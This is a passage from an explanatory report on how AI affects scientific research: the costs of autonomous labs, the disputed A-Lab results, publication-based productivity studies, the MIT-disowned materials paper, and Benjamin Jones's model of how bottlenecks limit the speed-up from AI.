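The last row shows that most of the original saving comes from choosing experiments well. Having a person follow an algorithm's suggestions with ordinary equipment costs $20,000 a search and saves $100,000. The robot saves only another $15,000. It may still be worth buying, but mainly for its speed, or because no one would want to do the experiments by hand.

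The example overstates the savings from automation because it assumes that every automated search replaces $120,000 of experiments. Many laboratories would never have paid for 600 experiments. They would have run 50 and accepted a worse answer, or skipped the question. For them, the platform provides better answers or more of them, and whether that is worth $500,000 depends on the value of those answers.

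### Keeping the machines running

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the overnight upkeep at the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always recover by themselves. The system then wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. A figure for the cost per experiment could easily leave out the student's work.

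*Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) lists more tasks that people do: refilling supplies, checking that everything is in the right place, teaching the robots and troubleshooting. The Acceleration Consortium itself calls robotics a critical bottleneck. Robots handle fragile labware clumsily, have trouble seeing transparent containers and often fail to adapt when something unexpected happens, so they can't yet work around the clock without people.

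*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes that self-driving laboratories rarely fail because of a slightly inferior algorithm. More often, they fail because they try mixtures that clog the dispenser or set too early, or because they rely on data that has gone out of date as reagents age and instruments drift. The acceleration factor measures the algorithm, so it misses these more common causes of failure.

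An unnoticed failure does more damage than a jam. If a robot dispenses too little of an ingredient, the algorithm receives a poor result and learns to avoid what may be a good recipe. *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that such errors compound, because each model update builds on the corrupted data and shapes the next experiments. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) recommends that laboratories distinguish between valid experiments with disappointing results, unreliable measurements, and mechanical breakdowns. A laboratory that scores all three as poor results misleads the algorithm, while one that blames every poor result on the hardware discards real findings.

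Engineers are working on how automated labs recover from faults. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a platform that restarts automatically after an unexpected fault, unless the same fault would happen again, as with a programming error or an impossible recipe. For safety, people and robots never share the platform's work area, so all experiments stop during maintenance. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that designers should plan for faults and human intervention from the start.

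Heavy use can also delay automated experiments. In the shared laboratory where OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran their protein experiments, mixtures meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes sat for up to 30 when the machines were busy, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

Better reporting would let buyers replace the invented numbers in the break-even table with real ones. Lab Manager describes proposed measures, including how long a system can run without intervention, how long one experiment takes and how much material it uses.

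### Eve: how much of a library to test

Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam, is more than a decade old, but its builders' analysis of when choosing which experiments to run saves money is still useful. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Eve with establishing the cycle of choosing, testing and learning in drug discovery, which later laboratories adapted to catalysts, materials and proteins.

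Drug companies usually look for promising compounds by testing every one in a large library. Eve could test a random part of the library, retest the apparent successes, and fit a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. The model then picked the next batch, favouring compounds that looked active or whose activity was very uncertain. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, calculated the benefit like this:

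net saving = cost of the tests skipped − value of the good compounds missed − cost of the learning cycles

Testing the search properly required thousands of cycles, far too many to run physically, so Williams and colleagues simulated it using Eve's existing results for all 14,400 compounds in one library. In their example, with a malaria enzyme as the target, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library, which skips between 7,200 and 9,600 tests. The saving grows with the size of the library and the price of the compounds, and shrinks when the learning cycles are slow.

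The baseline method tested every compound in a fixed random order. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try a better order, for example by simulating which compounds were likely to bind to the target. A chemist with such a simulation might have made part of the saving without Eve's learning cycles.

Eve's best-known discovery is that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. This discovery is not evidence for the cost model, because Eve made it by testing a whole library of about 1,600 approved drugs. Williams and colleagues considered that library too small for intelligent selection to be worthwhile.

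### A-Lab: 41 new materials, then 36 materials

In November 2023 the Berkeley team published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in *Nature*. It reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays, which helps to identify the crystals in it. If the target made up half of the product or less, an algorithm then used the failed reactions to suggest a better route.

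Within months, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined all 43 claimed successes, two of which had needed human help, and concluded that none was a new material. The main problem was that the computer predictions that supplied the targets gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the "new" materials were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Researchers can't always use X-ray patterns from powders to distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one, and the A-Lab's software had not ruled out the known, disordered compounds. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds fitted the pattern better.

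About two years after the original paper, *Nature* published a correction in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes, classed four as inconclusive, and dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and reports 36 successes out of 57.

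In the correction, the Berkeley team effectively concedes the argument about novelty, but not that the A-Lab misidentified most of its products. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis. Part of the remaining disagreement is over definitions, because the team counts a disordered version of a target as a success. *AEGIS*, from July 2026, still quotes the old figure of 41 out of 58.

The A-Lab clearly saved labour. It tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. But Szymanski and colleagues didn't have chemists attempt the same targets, so the paper doesn't show how much faster the laboratory was than people. Sisson says the laboratory now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Based on the 2023 rate, a human working at a hundredth of that speed would make one attempt every five days, and a chemist who heats several samples in the furnace together should be able to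 work faster than that.

Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36 materials. The learning algorithm accounts for the other six, a smaller contribution than headlines about autonomous discovery suggest.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, argue for counting attempts, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately instead of judging automated research systems by a single acceleration factor. For the A-Lab, this gives 353 attempts, about 106 recipes that worked, 36 confirmed targets and, if Leeman and colleagues are right, no new materials. A materials company could therefore learn very little about how quickly the lab finds new materials from a speed-up based on the number of attempts.

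### Protein at $422 a gram

OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein campaign has a clearer baseline. Its best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for a recipe Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. The team used the same ingredient prices as Olsen's group, which makes the comparison fairer. But they took the $698 from the published cost and yield, so the two figures come from different laboratories.

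The choice of baseline matters here too. The team mentions a commercial kit whose list price works out to $800,000 a gram, which would make the new mixture look about 1,900 times cheaper. They rightly warn that kit prices and ingredient costs aren't directly comparable, and they use the much tougher benchmark.

The cause of the $276-a-gram saving is harder to identify. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe. GPT-5 was choosing the amounts of the other ingredients, and their cost fell from $60 to $26 a gram, about an eighth of the saving. Most of the rest came from getting more protein out of less extract and DNA. The standard protocol fixed the doses of both at lower levels than in Olsen's recipe. If the yield had stayed at Olsen's level, those smaller doses alone would have produced half the saving, bringing the cost down to about $560 a gram.

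GPT-5's mixtures account for some of the increase in yield. But people also improved the way they prepared the cell extract and switched to a different DNA design after the third round. In the next round, GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and Olsen's paper, including the recipe it was trying to beat, and performance then jumped. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

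The $422 figure also comes from small tubes that people filled by hand to retest the best mixtures. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, the same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein per litre. Another mixture did better in the plates and cost only slightly more in tubes, at $430 a gram. The team also tried one of its top mixtures on twelve other proteins. Nine were detectable, and six reached levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

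The $422 covers the ingredients for a gram of protein but not the six-month search for the recipe. If the search cost $1 million, a hypothetical figure, users would have to make about 3.6 kilograms of the protein before the savings on ingredients covered it. At 3 grams per litre, that would take around 1,200 litres of the mixture, which the laboratory tested in volumes of 20 microlitres.

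## More output per scientist and the progress of a field

Most large-scale evidence on AI and research productivity comes from publication records, not from automated laboratories. These records are good for measuring gains to individual scientists, such as more papers, more citations and earlier promotion, but much worse for measuring whether a field has learned something useful that it would otherwise have missed or learned later.

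An AI tool can help the scientists who use it more than it helps their field. Suppose two groups are looking for the same catalyst, and each would need a year to find it. One group adopts an AI tool and finishes in six months. It gets the paper, the citations and perhaps the next grant, and the other group gets nothing for its work. The field benefits from having the catalyst six months early, but it doesn't get a second catalyst. Scientists also compete for jobs, readers and space in journals, so one scientist's gain can be another's loss. Some of the extra papers that scientists produce with AI are also of no use to anyone.

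### Three times as many papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 for signs of AI use. The study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, covers six natural sciences but excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers are about AI itself.

To find the AI papers, they trained BERT, an older language model, on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers by hand. Measured against those labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and the score falls both for papers wrongly flagged and for AI papers missed. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. These papers use methods that include neural networks and principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. The study therefore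 mostly covers machine learning as a research method, and includes chatbots only in its last few years.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, those who used AI averaged 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders sooner, after an average of 7.33 years instead of 8.70.

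Some of that head start may come from AI papers having smaller teams. Hao and colleagues treat a paper's last author as its leader, and AI papers average about 5.6 authors, against 6.9 for other papers. Since every paper has one last author, a researcher on a smaller team is more likely to be counted as a leader, even if AI does nothing for their career.

### Who adopts AI first

Able or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. The study also classes people as AI users if they have published an AI paper, so AI users would be more prolific on average even if AI papers were scattered at random and AI raised nobody's output. With 0.75% of papers using AI, a scientist with two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance.

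The study's supplement makes a better comparison, between 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers and 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never used it. By year ten, the AI users were publishing about 10% more papers a year and receiving 24% more citations. These differences are much smaller than the threefold and fivefold gaps, which suggests that those gaps mostly reflect which scientists use AI. Even 10% could overstate AI's effect, because scientists with similar early records may still differ in funding, supervisors or ambition. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

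The study's main figures have also changed a lot between versions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter from two Princeton computer scientists to the offices of two US senators, quotes an earlier version in which AI users published 67% more papers and became team leaders four years sooner.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of scientists who use language models with that of similar scientists who don't, based on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). To identify users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with the originals. They counted an author as a user from the first paper whose abstract resembled the GPT-3.5 versions. Users then posted 36% more papers than similar non-users on arXiv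 (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The increase was largest, at 43% to 89%, for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that the models mainly save time on writing in English.

These estimates have a timing problem. Authors are counted as users only when they post a paper, so the recorded date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that more productive scientists may have chosen to adopt.

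Preprints don't have to pass peer review, so the extra ones might be worthless. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) looked at peer-reviewed articles in the social sciences. It matched 53,709 authors whose writing had shifted towards words that chatbots favour with the same number whose writing had not. By 2025 the first group's output had risen by 72% relative to the second group's. The average prestige of the journals they published in rose by about 1%, so the extra articles were good enough for journals of similar prestige.

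But users can pull ahead of non-users without any growth in the total number of articles. If journals had room for exactly 200 articles, and users and non-users went from publishing 100 each to 126 and 74, users would be ahead by 70% while the total stayed the same. This is an extreme case, since journals can expand, but the 72% figure is compatible with anything from no growth in the total to a real increase of 72% among users. The gap had also reached 19% by 2023, when journals were still publishing many articles drafted before ChatGPT came out. Help with late revisions could explain some of that early gap, as could a tendency for energetic authors to adopt AI first.

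A randomised experiment avoids the bias that can arise when scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 31,020 new preprints, half of which were randomly selected to have feedback from a language model emailed to their authors. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group. Few preprints are revised in a given month, so this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clearest among less established authors and those outside English-speaking countries. The experiment is good evidence that AI feedback can change what scientists do, though the revisions didn't necessarily improve the papers. The control group also received no email, so some authors may have responded to the reminder more than to the advice.

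### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Editors could once treat sophisticated prose as weak evidence of careful research, because both take effort. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of abstracts by sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints with no signs of language model use, but with a lower chance among preprints with such signs. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

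A model can polish a weak paper as easily as a strong one, which would explain why complex writing stopped being a sign of quality. For it to become a sign of poor quality, authors with weaker research must also rely on the model more or edit its output less. Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality for papers posted from 2023 onwards, since good work can take years to get through review. The conference scores don't have that weakness.

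Authors who use AI to improve their prose benefit individually, but everyone loses a quick way of sorting papers. Asking authors to declare their use of AI has not helped much. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose it, and that disclosure lowers readers' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, which gives authors a reason not to disclose. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the reputation of authors and their universities. That would undo some of the gains that scientists outside the elite have made by using language models.

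### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Hao and colleagues also measured how much ground AI papers cover. A language model turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects sit close together. For a random sample of 1,000 papers, they calculated:

knowledge extent = distance from the average position of the papers to the paper farthest from it

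They repeated this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers in each field. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found something similar with a simpler measure. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated on a few topics than papers that reported no method, so using a method of any kind doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

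Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but their evidence doesn't go that far. They compared AI papers with other papers, which can't show what science would have covered without AI. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their usual work, science would cover as many topics as before. The range narrows only if they drop other topics to work on those that suit AI. That is plausible, given the career rewards and the greater use of AI in topics where papers often mention data, but Hao and colleagues didn't track whether scientists abandoned topics.

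Their other worrying result is that follow-on engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. Follow-on engagement is the share of pairs of papers citing the same work in which one paper also cites the other. Hao and colleagues interpret this as "lonely crowds" gathering around popular problems, with people duplicating one another's work because they don't read it. A more benign explanation is that many AI papers introduce methods, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who borrow the same method have no reason to cite each other. The papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers, by 3.46%, which fits this explanation better than it fits a crowd working on one problem.

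Whole fields show little sign of narrowing since ChatGPT was released. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers, drawn from 2.5 million full texts published between 2015 and 2025. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedical papers appeared to converge rapidly after 2022, but most of the decline in diversity disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' contributions. These results are more reassuring about chatbots than about machine learning in general, because a search for a sudden break in 2022 would miss a gradual narrowing that began earlier.

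In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as novelty combined with citations. Scientists who applied existing AI tools tended to combine old ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted the tools to their problem were more likely to introduce new concepts. Because the score includes citations, some of the advantage may reflect AI's popularity. Papers that are each original can still cluster together, for example when 50 groups apply the same new method to the same dataset.

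### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to answer most of these questions. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that gave 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool for designing compounds. Teams supposedly received the tool in random order, so the results would not have been skewed by differences between scientists who chose to adopt it and those who didn't. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes, and that the new materials were more novel. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less.

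Aidan Toner-Rodgers was then a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper, and Futurism reports that Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic". Acemoglu and David Autor, another MIT economist, later doubted the paper and took their concerns to MIT.

On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asks arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also says the author is no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the findings, and they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Student privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so the public still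 doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

Several arguments lose their main support without the paper:

- AI makes scientists in a working company laboratory more productive. Toner-Rodgers presented the study as the first causal evidence of this. The publication studies can't replace it, because they are either observational or, in the case of the feedback experiment, about revisions to preprints.
- The extra discoveries carry through to patents and products without getting stuck at a later stage.
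- AI leads scientists towards unfamiliar materials and away from well-understood ones.
- The best scientists gain most, because they are better at judging which of the machine's suggestions to test. Studies of language models find larger gains among newcomers and non-native speakers of English, but those are gains in writing, and choosing compounds may be different.
- Economic forecasts that ignore AI's effect on science, such as Acemoglu's, are missing something that is already happening.

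Any of these claims may still be true. That the paper was discredited isn't evidence against them, but anyone who believed them because of the paper should be unsure again.

### Could more papers mean less progress?

Proof that AI raises scientists' output wouldn't show that it helps science. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that AI may slow scientific progress. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

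Narayanan and Kapoor begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. As evidence, they cite the disputed decline in disruptiveness, the fall in research productivity, and the age of discoveries that win Nobel Prizes. In 1970, 90% of prizewinning discoveries were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. This evidence is stronger for a decline in progress per paper than for a decline in total progress. The Nobel trend is also ambiguous, because winners would wait longer if prizeworthy discoveries accumulated faster than committees could reward them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the trend in total progress is less clear than the trend in progress relative to effort.

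The number of papers may be part of the reason a field's progress slows. Scientists can read only so much, so in a crowded field they stick to famous papers and new ideas get lost. Universities that count publications make this worse by rewarding several safe papers over one risky one. But AI could ease the limit on reading. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models later cited more books, as well as papers that were slightly newer and less well known.

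If overproduction slows science, then a tool that makes papers easier to produce should slow it further. But this assumes that AI helps more with writing papers than with making discoveries, and one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own arguments gives reason to doubt that. They reject the idea that science is slowing because the easy discoveries are gone, since better tools keep opening up new fields, and AI could be one of those tools. They also see a possible benefit in papers becoming very easy to produce, because this might force universities to stop counting them.

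Narayanan and Kapoor also have concerns that don't depend on overproduction, including error. Reviews have found mistakes in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, such as testing a model on data it was trained on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Many of those reviews found mistakes in most of the papers they examined. The problem is serious, but it stems more from poorly trained users than from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to projects that use AI to find errors in published work.

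Another concern is that accurate predictions can keep scientists using a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. A scientist with an accurate AI model may likewise feel no need for a better theory. But prediction can also reveal what a theory leaves out, as it did in the study of judges and mug shots. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in weather forecasting or making materials, a reliable prediction may be most of what people want.

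Their last concern is that AI may solve problems without improving people's understanding. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. His papers were hard to follow, and little credit seemed left to win. An AI system that solved a field's best-known problems could have the same effect. But part of the trouble was poor explanation, and AI can help explain results as well as prove them. Whether anyone uses it that way depends on whether universities reward explanation.

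A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objects that it concerns models like those of July 2025, while the optimists it criticises are talking about far more capable ones. This is a good reply to the worries about errors and shallow predictions, which better models might fix, but a weaker reply to the worry about attention. More capable models would produce even more papers for the same number of readers, unless scientists also hand over much of the reading.

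## How the slowest steps limit the gain

AI speeds up some research steps far more than others, and the slower ones limit how much the whole project gains. Suppose an experiment takes a week and analysing the results takes another week. If AI cuts the analysis to ten minutes, the project still takes just over a week, and even faster analysis could save at most ten minutes more. The experiment has become a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole project because improving the other steps cannot replace it.

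The economist Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden-of-knowledge explanation for the slowdown in research, models how the slowest steps limit the gain from AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He distinguishes how many research tasks AI can do from how well it does them, which discussions of AI often conflate.

### A model with three quantities

Jones considers a laboratory that has a fixed budget and wants to make as much progress with it as possible. Three quantities determine how much machines help:

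- **g** is the share of research tasks that machines do.
- **C** is the machines' cost advantage at those tasks. If C is 100, a dollar spent on machines gets 100 times as much of a task done as a dollar spent on people.
- **θ** (theta) describes how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Jones takes it to be negative, and the further below zero it is, the worse tasks substitute for one another. At minus infinity they can't substitute at all, just as extra flour can't replace the eggs in a cake.

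Compared with spending the same budget entirely on people, the laboratory progresses faster by this factor:

speed-up = [g × C^(θ/(1−θ)) + (1 − g)]^((1−θ)/θ)

When θ is −1, the formula simplifies to:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [g/√C + (1 − g)]²

If machines do half the tasks (g = 0.5) at a hundredth of the human cost (C = 100), the bracket is 0.5/10 + 0.5, or 0.55. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.55², or only about 3.3.

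The laboratory does best by spending 91% of its budget on the tasks that people still do, which gives each of them 1.8 times as much work as before. The remaining 9% buys 18 times as much work on each machine task. Progress depends on the harmonic mean of these two multiples, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. If the machines became infinitely productive, the laboratory could spend everything on the human tasks and double the work on each, and the speed-up would reach its ceiling of 4.

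If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the extra machine work is useless and the only gain is the cost saving. A project that used to cost $100 now costs $50 for the human half and 50 cents for the machine half. The same budget pays for 1.98 times as many projects, and better machines can't raise that above 2.

### Why doing more tasks can beat doing them better

The table applies the formula to other values.

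| Share of tasks machines do | Cost advantage | Speed-up if θ = −1 | Speed-up with no substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 100 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 28 | 9.2 |
| 90% | Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

A laboratory whose machines do half the tasks at a hundredth of the cost gains more from automating another tenth of its tasks (4.7) than from making the existing machines infinitely good (4). Improving the existing machines saves little because the laboratory already spends little on the tasks they do. Automating another task cuts a larger expense.

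The machines' skill still matters. When they do 90% of the tasks, raising their cost advantage, C, from 10 to 100 quadruples the speed-up. If they cost as much as people for the same work, C is 1 and the speed-up is also 1, meaning no gain, however many tasks they take over.

Jones's examples start from today's laboratories, which spend roughly a third of their budgets on things other than labour. With θ at −1, infinite productivity at everything in that third would make progress 2.25 times as fast. But the third includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators, which better AI doesn't replace. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, progress is 1.44 times as fast. The gains are much larger if machines also take over what people do now. Infinitely capable machines that did all the non-labour tasks and a quarter of the human ones would make progress 4 times as fast. If they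 did 90% of the human tasks, progress would be 225 times as fast.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones calculates that even this would speed up progress less than tenfold if θ is −1 and people still have to do more than about half of the research tasks they do now.

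Benchmark scores can therefore mislead. An exam adds up the marks, so an AI that answers 90% of the questions correctly scores 90%. But one failed task can stop a research project, just as one failed system can keep a rocket from reaching orbit. Jones suggests that tests of research ability should break a project into its tasks, measure cost and success on each, and give the weakest results more weight.

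### How well research tasks substitute for one another

The speed-up depends heavily on θ. With 90% of tasks automated and a cost advantage of 100, the speed-up is 28-fold if θ is −1 but 9-fold if tasks can't substitute for one another.

Jones takes the value of −1 from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. The estimate is a reasonable starting point, but the study looked at what happens when the people on a team vary, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI. Even if a brilliant co-author can't make up for a weak one, a million simulations might still make up for a shortage of experiments.

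The other argument is historical. Computers can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they did. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by similarly huge factors. Jones also cites AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes without greatly accelerating drug design as a whole. These cases show that a huge improvement in one step does not guarantee a similar improvement overall. They are less informative about AI that improves many steps at once, which none of the older tools did.

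### What the model leaves out

Jones assumes that people can do every research task and are equally good at all of them. But nobody could predict 200 million protein structures by hand, so a comparison with all-human research understates what some machines add.

Most of the other simplifications probably make the speed-up look too large. For example, the model keeps the prices of labour and machines fixed. If every laboratory spent its savings on technicians for the remaining human tasks, technicians' wages would rise and the money would buy less. The model also measures progress per dollar and assumes that money can move freely to whichever task needs it, but some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a cell culture needs two weeks to grow, a laboratory can pay for more cultures but can't make them grow faster.

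The list of tasks is also fixed, although new tools often create new work. The economist Bronwyn Hall gives an example in a comment on the paper that Jones discusses. She points to particle physics, where computers radically improved some central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones.

The formula gives only the initial speed-up. Jones expects the gain to shrink over time for outcomes that grow by a steady percentage, such as chip density or GDP per person, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

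### What scientists use AI for

In the autumn of 2026, three companies that sell AI to scientists published studies of how scientists use it. Together, the studies are the best available evidence of which research steps scientists use AI for. All three companies have a commercial interest in reporting large gains, and most of their productivity figures come from users' own reports or from assumptions.

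The broadest study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), came out in September from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech group. Its three lead researchers all work at Google or DeepMind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they use AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

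The scientists also reported that quantitative and computational work had become faster, while physical experiments and checking had become the bottlenecks. They had more untested hypotheses waiting, spent substantial time verifying AI output, and tended to choose safer questions. Jones's model predicts this pattern, and it is more believable than the time saving because Google gains nothing from reporting it. The seven hours saved are also the scientists' own estimate, and they may have forgotten to subtract the time they spent checking.

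Anthropic followed on 5 November with *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and others. It covers 207,049 research sessions on personal accounts in August and September, about 129,000 in the Claude chatbot and 78,000 in Claude Code, a programming tool. A language model sorted the sessions by field and task without showing the researchers their content. The team also surveyed 528 scientists.

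A Korean summary, 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, compares the sessions with how scientists divide their research time:

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

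Scientists in the survey rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important activities for new discoveries, but they use Claude least for these two. This doesn't prove that AI is bad at generating ideas, because a good idea may take one conversation while debugging a program takes twenty.

On 5,000 invented transcripts with known answers, the language model that did the sorting identified the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time. 박 reports that the main correlations hardly changed when the team used only the sessions that the model sorted with high confidence.

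*Science at the Frontier* (2026), an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a plan that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. Two of the three work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions.

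Of the 251 participants who also answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), they made this forecast by imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimating how much sooner it would come with AI. They also estimated that research tasks now go almost twice as fast, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. They thought that coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limits AI's value. Everyone in the sample had volunteered to use the product. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in 许's report, doubts the productivity estimates because people judge their own productivity badly and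 AI enthusiasts judge it worse.

Even if the estimate for coding is right, it covers only one step of a research project. A scientist who spends a fifth of a project on code and now writes it three times as fast finishes the project in 87% of the original time.

### Where Anthropic's factor of 16 comes from

Anthropic's report also contains the most quoted number from the three studies, a possible 16-fold increase in research output. The team calculated how output on a fixed budget would change under different assumptions. The factors that drive the results are clearest in chemistry and the arts.

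| Field | Output with today's AI, used everywhere | Output if AI did every non-physical step |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |
| The arts | 1.35 times | 15 to 16 times |

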